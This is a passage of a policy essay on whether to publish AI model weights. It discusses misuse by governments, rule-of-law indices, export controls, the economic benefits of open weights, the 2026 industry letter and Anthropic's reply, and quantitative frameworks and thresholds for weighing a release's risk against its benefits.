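| Train leading models | Its own companies' models | Little, unless the published model is well ahead of them |
| Run large models but not train them | Older open models, or a service from a foreign company willing to serve it | A better model, with no provider to refuse, watch or cut it off |
| Run only small models | Small open models, or rented computers abroad | Little from a large model until hardware gets cheaper, but more from a small one |

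A release is therefore most likely to change what a government can do if the government has some money and engineers but no frontier developer of its own. How much it changes depends on who else would serve that government. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, pitches "sovereign AI agents" directly to governments in China's Belt and Road investment programme. A secret police force that Anthropic turns away may be able to buy help from such a company.

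A ministry that can already buy similar tools from a vendor still gains something from a downloaded model. A vendor learns what its customer is doing and can raise the price, report abuse or withdraw under diplomatic pressure, and its staff may leak documents to journalists. If the ministry runs the model itself, fewer outsiders know what it is doing and none of them can end the service. The release may therefore add more to the ministry's secrecy and independence than to its abilities.

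The same independence is valuable to governments that respect their citizens' rights. A small state that runs its tax office or courts on a foreign company's service has to worry about the company's prices and about what the company's government might do. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. Sharma reports that developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models have mixed American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country.

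Citizens can gain independence too, since a person in a censored country can in principle run a model at home that answers political questions without sending the questions to anyone else. Chinese developers often train political restrictions into their models, but other people can remove these with further training, as they do with refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 and published the result as R1 1776.

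Webster doubts that this threatens the Chinese government, because dissidents would still have to reach others through platforms the state monitors, and few could afford the hardware for the best models. These are good reasons to think that open models won't bring down a well-organised police state. But a student who only wants an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre doesn't need to reach anyone else, and a small model may be enough.

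An open model can therefore weaken a censor's control over what individuals read and also help the censor read everyone's posts. The state usually gains more, because it has the intercepted messages, the computers and the power to arrest people. In countries where the government is tolerable but foreign companies are unreliable, citizens and public services may well gain more.

### Using rule-of-law indices

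An assessor who can't investigate every country can start with published scores. The World Justice Project, a US non-profit, surveys households and legal experts in more than 140 countries. It scores each country from 0 to 1 on eight factors, including order and security, civil and criminal justice, constraints on government powers, and fundamental rights.

The overall rule-of-law score is the wrong one to use because it averages the strength of policing and courts with the strength of limits on the state. Suppose a country scores 0.85 on policing and courts and 0.35 on limits on the state, while its neighbour scores the reverse. If the two groups of factors count equally, both countries score 0.60 overall. In the first, the police would probably catch a fraudster, but the interior ministry could read everyone's messages. In the second, the ministry would have to answer to a judge, but the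 fraudster would probably escape. A hospital might operate well in either country, but it would need to protect its records from official demands in the first and set up its own system for compensating injured patients in the second.

Real countries also show such differences. China and the United Arab Emirates score considerably better on order and security than on fundamental rights. To judge the risk of misuse by private people, an assessor should look at the scores for criminal justice, civil justice and the enforcement of regulations. The scores for constraints on government powers and fundamental rights are better indicators of how the state may behave. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net*, which covers about 70 countries, adds detail on censorship and surveillance. The World Bank publishes margins of error with its governance scores, which help an assessor judge whether a gap between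 two countries is meaningful.

A high rule-of-law score doesn't rule out abuse. The Netherlands regularly ranks near the top of the World Justice Project's index, yet its tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The authority chose whom to investigate partly with a risk model that took nationality into account. Journalists, members of parliament and courts eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. A high score suggests that abuse will be exposed and its victims compensated, but this can take years.

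Surveys are also poor at detecting secret programmes, because people can't report surveillance they don't know about. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War also involved the US government, which most indices rate fairly well. Indices mainly measure how a state treats people within its borders, and a country with excellent courts may still give foreigners abroad little protection from its intelligence agencies or army.

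Rule-of-law scores describe the recent past, but published weights last indefinitely. Most countries' scores fell in the 2025 edition of the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index. Before relying on a favourable score, it makes sense to ask whether a less scrupulous government could take over the same system after the next election. A contract for a single deployment can require the operator to delete sensitive data or allow outside inspections, but no such condition would bind the later government if the weights were public.

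The scores are most useful when the assessor combines them with facts about what the government can do. Suppose an interior ministry has bought phone-hacking software before, can afford a few million dollars of hardware, and answers to no independent judge. A model that reads the country's minority languages much better than earlier open models could make a large difference there. The same low score would matter less if the ministry had no computers or already had an equally good model. The assessor should look for purchasing records, court cases and reports by local journalists, none of which appear in the score.

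For a public release, the assessor also needs to ask how many people each government could reach and whether the release changes what that government can do.

### Why borders give little control over published files

States usually use export controls to keep dangerous technology from foreign governments. These controls work on goods that pass through customs and can work on a service that one company runs, but a published file can cross borders within minutes. American export law has long treated published information differently from secrets. The Biden administration followed that approach in January 2025 with a rule that controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but left out models whose weights were public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

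On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. This was the first American export control on an AI model in use, rather than on the chips that train it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

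According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported on 1 July that the department was lifting the restrictions.

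The order shows how much control a state has over a hosted model. One letter to one company ended access worldwide, but it could not have recalled published weights.

The export controls also raise a question about the rule of law in the exporting country. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, called them "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law, and that these controls did not follow one. A foreign hospital that depended on Fable lost it because of a decision the hospital could neither see nor appeal. Its access to a closed model was only as reliable as the legal system of the provider's country.

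The order gave other developers a strong selling point. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and marketed it on the promise of access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as free of the risk of export controls. Both companies must have built their models well before the order, so it can't have caused the releases.

In China, by contrast, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, on 16 October 2026 and asked for comments until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, such as sales of intellectual property to foreign companies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), one stated aim is to prevent misuse, including by systems that generate and modify malicious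 software on their own.

According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026), the draft would require an export licence for a model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model had at least two trillion weights, or it ranked among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, and DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights but ranks among the ten best. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the open versions of both models would not need a licence.

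商务部 (2026) explained that future open-source releases of AI technology would also qualify for automatic licences, which it expects to grant more or less on filing. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces without any export licence for the model. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, with easier terms if the Chinese company used its own cloud there. As drafted, the controls would therefore mostly affect private deals. A company could more easily put weights on the internet, where every government could get them, than install an unpublished model for one foreign customer.

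The draft still gives the Chinese government a way to intervene, because it could later stop issuing the automatic licences. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry discussed possible curbs on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, including a ban on public release. Webster also thinks the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Such a ban could work only on models whose weights had not yet been published, so it would come too late for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published while the ministry was still collecting comments on the draft.

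After a model's weights are published, a government can still try to control the hardware needed to run it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued controls on advanced chips and on some remote use of computing power at foreign data centres, which the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). These controls could make it harder for some governments to run the largest models for millions of people. They do much less to restrict small models that run on ordinary computers. Chip shortages also affect hospitals as well as secret police.

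Sharma gives an example of how much influence hardware can bring. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept the weights without American approval, but it still cared about its access to chips and its relations with the United States.

Governments can also restrict their own purchases. Sharma reports that every limit Congress has enacted on Chinese models works this way, for example by removing DeepSeek from Pentagon systems, and that a ban on downloads may be unlawful. A third article in Just Security notes that requiring developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model would end open access. Such checks would also do little about misuse at home.

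Sharma thinks the strongest influence the publisher's country retains comes from the next release. Governments that build on a model family want its improvements and have to keep returning to the same supplier for them. The threat of withholding a better model could influence a ministry that wants to keep its public services up to date, but it would have much less effect on a police force whose current copy already reads messages well enough.

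## Counting the benefits that other kinds of access cannot give

Governments that build on a published model gain some independence from foreign providers, while hospitals, researchers and small companies gain privacy, control and lower prices. A developer can count such gains in favour of publishing only to the extent that people couldn't have got them another way:

added benefit = value with the published weights − value with the best alternative

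Suppose a company processes ten billion tokens a month. At average 2026 prices, a closed model would cost it about $7,000 and an open-weight one about $1,300. A developer then releases a new open-weight model that does the same work for $1,000. The release saves the company $300 a month if the older open model was good enough, or $6,000 if only closed models could do the work before.

The best alternative depends on what the user wants.

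| Benefit | Closest substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Research on model internals | Weights given to vetted researchers | Freedom from the developer's choice of researchers |
| Confidential work | A closed service under a strict contract | Proof that no outsider sees the data |
| Offline use | An older open model that fits the device | Newer abilities |
| Neglected languages and trades | Hosted fine-tuning | A copy that its makers can keep and share |
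| Low prices | Older open models | The new model's quality |
| Independence from large firms | Contracts with several providers | A copy that nobody can withdraw |

### Studying how models work

Some research is impossible without the weights. For example, a researcher can find out which part of a network produces refusals by changing the activity inside the model and observing how the answers change. Ordinary commercial services don't let researchers change that activity. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings from conference papers on AI, contains many more interventional findings (results from changing something and observing the effect) about open-weight models than about closed models, for which it has almost none.

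How much this favours a new release depends on the research. A student who wants to know how models store facts can use an older open model, but a team studying an ability that only the newest models have cannot. The developer could give that team the weights privately, but it could refuse access to its critics, and other scientists couldn't check the team's results unless it gave them access too.

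Published weights also let people repeat old experiments after a provider retires a model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, nearly half of the papers it covered from the era of large language models. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of them, so one company's retirement schedule affects a large share of the field. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open-weight models wherever they can. A closed provider could solve much of the problem by publishing a model's weights when it retires the model. This would add little risk if stronger open models were available by then.

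Weights alone don't allow full replication, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, because retraining a model to check how a behaviour arose also requires its training data and code.

Many scientists evidently find closed services adequate. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one in 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using one. They accounted for 44% of the increase in open-weight use since 2023, although they wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a researcher in Beijing has fewer alternatives than one in Boston and gains more from the same release.

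### Private and offline use

The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data and for regulated work. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found them more popular in highly regulated industries, though still far from the norm in business. Neither says how many users have no other acceptable option.

A contract that requires a closed provider to store data in a particular country and then delete it will satisfy many users with sensitive data. But a hospital that can't legally send records to another company, or a newspaper that fears the provider's government, needs the weights on its own machines. A developer could supply those weights under a private licence without releasing them publicly.

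Using an open-weight model doesn't always keep data in house, either. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American hosting company's servers, so another firm still handles the data.

Farmers who use AI to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal need a model that runs on their phone. Phones can only run small models, which are usually much less dangerous than leading ones. Offline use is therefore a good reason to publish small models but a weak reason to publish a model that needs a rack of processors. Armies also value offline use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that required models from four domestic companies to run on an isolated network.

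### Neglected languages and trades

A commercial developer has little reason to improve its model for a language with 50,000 speakers. Tse and colleagues list adaptation to such languages, and to specialised professions, among the benefits of open weights, but they offer no measurements.

The available numbers cover adaptation in general. By March 2026, people had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. Many of these derivatives are compressed copies or experiments, and the count doesn't show how many serve a neglected group.

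*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, found that scientists who adopted an open model customised it in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models. Part of the difference is probably because people who intend to customise a model choose an open one. The 18% shows that some customisation is possible without the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning can serve an accounting firm well, since the firm can pay for it and doesn't need to share the result. It is less suitable for volunteers adapting a model to their language, because they can't pass on a closed model and the provider can retire it. They could adapt an older open model instead, so a new release helps them most if it already handles their language better than the older one.

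### Price and competition

The best evidence of benefits concerns price. In September 2026 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) and the financial news service 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) report these figures from Menlo's study:

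| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 19% | 81% |
| Share of spending on models | 4% | 96% |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Growth in tokens over a year | 22.5-fold | 12.1-fold |

If companies had paid the average closed price for every token, their bill would have been about 18% higher. They probably saved less than that, because some would otherwise have chosen a cheaper closed model or used fewer tokens. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of open models.

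Some firms save far more. Lindy, a company with 25 staff, was spending more on AI than on salaries. In June it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model. By its own account, this cut the cost of running models by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. 凤凰网科技's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) also reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending by moving routine work, such as summarising documents, to Chinese models.

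The researchers Nagle and Yue estimated that better use of open models could save the world about $25 billion a year. According to MIT Sloan, open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, but handled only 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can easily switch models. Some of the estimated savings may not be real, because a model that scores 90% as well on tests can still fail at the tasks a company cares about most. The open-weight share on OpenRouter has since risen to 69.1%, according to Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, though he warns that the site doesn't represent the whole AI economy.

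A closed provider could also charge $0.13, so low prices don't require public weights. But when the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the same model, and a host that raises its price loses customers to the others. The developer can't end that competition by changing its mind. The benefit of a further release depends on which models are already available. The first good open model in a field can force every provider to cut prices, while the tenth will hardly affect prices.

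### American adopters and the security objections

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from three companies:

- Airbnb uses Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
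- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere is the company behind Cursor and its Kimi-based Composer 2 model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The chairmen concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to customise, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairmen want less reliance on China, so their conclusion is fairly strong evidence that the benefits are real. Three companies are too few to show how common such use is, but the chairmen also found that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

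Some of their security objections concern the companies' own use. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models censor and manipulate information. The November report cites researchers who found that some of these models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company with the weights can test for such faults before deploying the model, but may miss those that appear only in unusual circumstances. The chairmen accept that hosting the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

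Other objections concern what criminals do with the same models. The chairmen cite reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also say it costs about $4,400 to strip most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model. These are serious drawbacks of publishing the weights, but stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not reduce them.

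The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they also want the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. They object to weights published by Chinese developers, and would like American developers to publish more.

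### Whether power spreads

Supporters of open weights hope that publishing them will prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but business spending on AI has so far become more concentrated. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of it in 2026, or $122.7 billion, up from 50% a year earlier. Spending on open-weight models is also concentrated, with 61% going to Moonshot's Kimi models and 89% to Chinese models overall.

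Users of free weights also depend on whoever owns the hardware, since most companies rent the expensive machines that the largest models need. Few have the skills to adapt a model alone. Only 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's study trained models further after release, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner. Some power therefore passes from model developers to cloud companies and chipmakers. But customers can usually move an open-weight model to another host, while a closed model is available only from its provider and the provider's chosen partners.

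The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence doesn't support such a pessimistic comparison. The company estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, since the public learned which model Composer 2 was built on only when an independent programmer identified it.

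Companies can still come to depend on a foreign developer for future models. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. But a company that had downloaded a model could keep using it while looking for a replacement. Customers of Claude Fable 5 could not do this when an American order shut the service down in June. With public weights, companies risk falling gradually behind instead of suddenly losing access, and most businesses can manage that risk better.

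### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

These benefits became a political issue in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

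The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their data and models. They admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think relying on a few closed models is also risky, because those models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also expect open models to help cyber defenders, and to become safer as more people examine them, just as open-source software did.

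Many signatories would also profit. Nvidia sells processors, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that can run any model. Coinbase had already cut its costs with Chinese models, and DoorDash signed while the House committees were investigating its use of them. OpenAI's motives are less clear. It mostly sells closed models, and two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described it as sharing Anthropic's opposition. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing".

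Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). In the company's reply on 27 July, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers control and increase competition for at least some uses. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models because a ban would protect Anthropic and its rivals from competition without stopping criminals or addressing his main worry, authoritarian governments' own AI.

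Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

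Anthropic has an interest here too, since mandatory tests could delay or block free competitors. The White House adviser David Sacks and other critics call this regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. The exemption partly addresses the charge, but Amodei doesn't specify in his reply how capable a model must be to require testing, or who would decide. The threshold could be low enough to cover many small developers, or high enough to cover only a few companies that can afford the tests.

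The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read source code, find a mistake and correct it, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. *Modelpedia* shows that researchers learn things from open weights that they can't learn from a closed service. But this doesn't mean they will find a dangerous fault before someone exploits it, or that users will replace the faulty copy.

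The two sides disagree mainly about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the evidence before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense if a model can be withdrawn or its worst effects are small, but not if it might help cause an epidemic.

The letter also undermines the case for exempting the strongest models from testing. Its signatories recommend using frontier models only for frontier problems, and cheaper, specialised models for everything else. If they are right, most of the everyday benefits they describe come from models that Amodei would exempt from testing. If testing delayed a leading model by two months, its users would go two months without whatever it could do that existing open models couldn't. That could be a real loss to a laboratory working on a difficult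 problem, but Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer its guests during the delay.

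## Weighing the factors and choosing how to release

After answering the six questions about a model, a developer still has to turn the answers into a decision, and so far each developer does this in its own way. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI explained how it had tested gpt-oss, while DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Those releases may have been just as safe, but outsiders have to trust the companies on that.

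### Four dimensions and three zones

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published one of the most detailed methods for combining the factors. Tse and colleagues assess a planned release along four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. The people range from ordinary users, who rely on tricks that others publish, to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer.
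- Enabling capability: what the most capable of these people could get out of the model after retraining it.
- Societal resilience: how much harm society can prevent, withstand and recover from, for example by patching software quickly or screening DNA orders.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates. The release becomes unacceptable when that danger exceeds society's resilience, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year can be acceptable to release the next. Developers then place the model in a zone.

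| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, such as help with a biological attack | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

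The yellow zone is much harder to manage for an open-weight model, because the developer can't enforce filters or account checks once the weights are out. In practice, yellow therefore means "don't publish yet", which is roughly how Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 during the two weeks when security partners had the model.

Tse and colleagues give no rule for trading off the four dimensions. They recommend a "holistic judgment" and accept that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. Two reviewers could agree on every fact but put the model in different zones because only one thinks fast patching makes up for a certain level of hacking ability. A developer that wants to publish can also choose the green zone first and find reasons afterwards. Putting numbers on the factors still requires judgment, but it lets other people see where that judgment was used.

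### A worked illustration

The example below uses invented figures and describes no real model.

added yearly harm = N × q × r × (s₁ − s₀) × L

- N is the number of attacks that people would attempt in a year.
- q is the share of those attempts that the law neither deters nor stops.
- r is the share of attackers who get a copy without safeguards.
- s₁ is an attacker's chance of success with such a copy, and s₀ the chance with the best alternative.
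- L is the loss from each successful attack.

For simplicity, the formula treats a model with working safeguards as harmless. If the published model hardly ever refuses, r should be 1 from the start.

Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year worldwide, each success costs $100 million, and publishing the weights brings $60 million a year in benefits that no other form of access would give.

| Situation | q | r | s₁ − s₀ | Added harm a year | Net effect a year |
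|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0001 | $5m | +$55m |
| Strong model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.002 | $100m | −$40m |
| Strong model, safeguards stop nine attackers in ten | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.002 | $10m | +$50m |
| Strong model, effective law everywhere | 0.2 | 1 | 0.002 | $40m | +$20m |
| Strong model, effective law for only half the attempts | 0.2 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.002 | $110m | −$50m |

The developer can publish the weak model even though every attacker removes its safeguards. The strong model causes only one extra successful attack a year, but the harm from that attack outweighs the model's benefits.

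With q at 0.5 and r at 1, harms and benefits balance when the model raises the chance of success by 0.12 percentage points, or one extra success in about 833 attempts that the law does not stop. No trial with volunteers is likely to detect such a small increase. Even if 1,000 volunteers all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Developers therefore have to estimate the increase indirectly, from exams, practice targets and assumptions about the other barriers an attacker faces.

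With durable safeguards, releasing the strong model gains $50 million a year, but only until somebody publishes a copy with the safeguards removed. Then r rises to 1 and the release loses $40 million a year. If the model matters for three years before better open models replace it, the safeguards have to hold for more than 16 months for the release to come out ahead. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, people published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed, according to Özcan and colleagues.

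### Why the whole world counts

In the last row of the table, half of the attempts come from countries where police and courts work well, and these cause $20 million of harm. The other half come from countries where police and courts work poorly, and cause $90 million. Weights published in one country can be used in all of them, and criminals in the second group may well choose victims in the first. A regulator in the first group who compares only $30 million of local benefits with $20 million of harm from local criminals might see a good case for publishing, but would be leaving out the harm done by criminals abroad.

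A provider that kept the weights could serve the first group and refuse the second. This would avoid most of the harm, but along with the fraudsters, the provider would turn away a great many honest people, such as the law firm, because they live in weakly governed countries.

Four of the five rows describe the same model, and the release is beneficial in two of them. So whether a model this capable is safe to publish depends on how durable the safeguards are, where attackers work and what they could use instead. All of these change over time. For example, a rival's release raises s₀ and reduces the harm that this release adds.

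The formula also leaves out abuse by governments. A secret police force that no court restrains has a q of 1 at home. Any dollar figure for an imprisoned dissident would be arbitrary, so it makes more sense to describe this harm separately than to hide it in the total.

### How far to trust the sum

When we multiply the factors, their errors multiply too. Suppose we know N, s₁ − s₀ and L only to within a factor of three in either direction. If the three errors are independent, the harm from the strong model is between about $15 million and $670 million a year. If they are all in the same direction, the range is about $4 million to $2.7 billion a year.

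Published calculations have the same problem. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues multiplied the number of cyberattacks by their chance of success and the harm from each, subtracted the harm that would occur without AI, and scaled the result by how widely people could use the model. They estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, offered to the public through a service, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They note that open weights could be worse.

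That figure depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The team chose many of the other inputs itself, including how much each form of access changes the harm, and it assumed that defenders get no help from AI. It therefore trusts only the broad result that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Crime figures from the next few years should give a first rough check, because GLM-5.3, which is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, has been public since about the end of August 2026, and an increase of $67.9 billion would be about 14% of the estimated worldwide total. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to give a number.

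#### Rare catastrophes

A very rare event can outweigh all the other expected harms and benefits. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the danger from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. It considers a future AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without further precautions, it estimates, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers, six experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a somewhat lower median of 8,000 deaths a year.

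Suppose the weak model above also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm rises by $100 million a year, which turns a gain of $55 million a year into a loss of $45 million. Yet there is a 99% chance that ten years would pass without the disaster, and the release would look like an obvious success the whole time. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the release is still worth $45 million a year. Nobody can tell from experience which of these two probabilities is right, so a good record so far is weak evidence about the largest risks.

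#### Factors that move together

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the same people score high on several factors. Skilled criminals, for example, are better at avoiding the police, getting a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, and using it.

| Attackers | Attempts | q | r | s₁ − s₀ | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | $90m |
| Everyone else | 900 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.001 | $3.6m |
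| All, using average values | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.0019 | $16m |

The true total is about $94 million, nearly six times the figure calculated from averages. With benefits of $60 million, averaging would make a harmful release look beneficial. Developers can avoid this error by calculating the harm separately for each kind of attacker, as Righetti does for laboratory biologists, other science graduates and the rest of the population. Zhang wants developers to write down which attackers they are considering before they run their tests, just as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer can decide after a bad result that the test covered the wrong attackers.

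The number of attempts may also depend on the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) analysed nine kinds of attack and estimated that AI raised the risk in seven. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, with none of the four consistently the main cause. Suppose the strong model raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.2%, and its low price also raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500. With q at 0.5 and r at 1, the added harm is then $400 million a year instead of $100 million, because each of the 500 extra attempts adds the full 1.2% chance of success, not just the improvement of 0.2 percentage points.

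### Fixed limits

Since the sum is so unreliable, a developer might prefer a limit it never crosses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk from limits on what a model can do. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

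A capability threshold, by contrast, is based on a test result. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger precautions for any model that completes the simulated network attack on The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. They report that GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. They fix the budget because a model that fails within 100 million tokens may succeed with more. They describe the test as a trigger for closer scrutiny, not a rule for deciding on release.

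Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because people care about harm rather than test scores. Risk thresholds also let a company treat hacking and biology consistently, and they make it harder to decide after the tests that whatever risk turned up is acceptable. But risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They would like regulators to define acceptable risk eventually, because companies have less legitimacy to define it.

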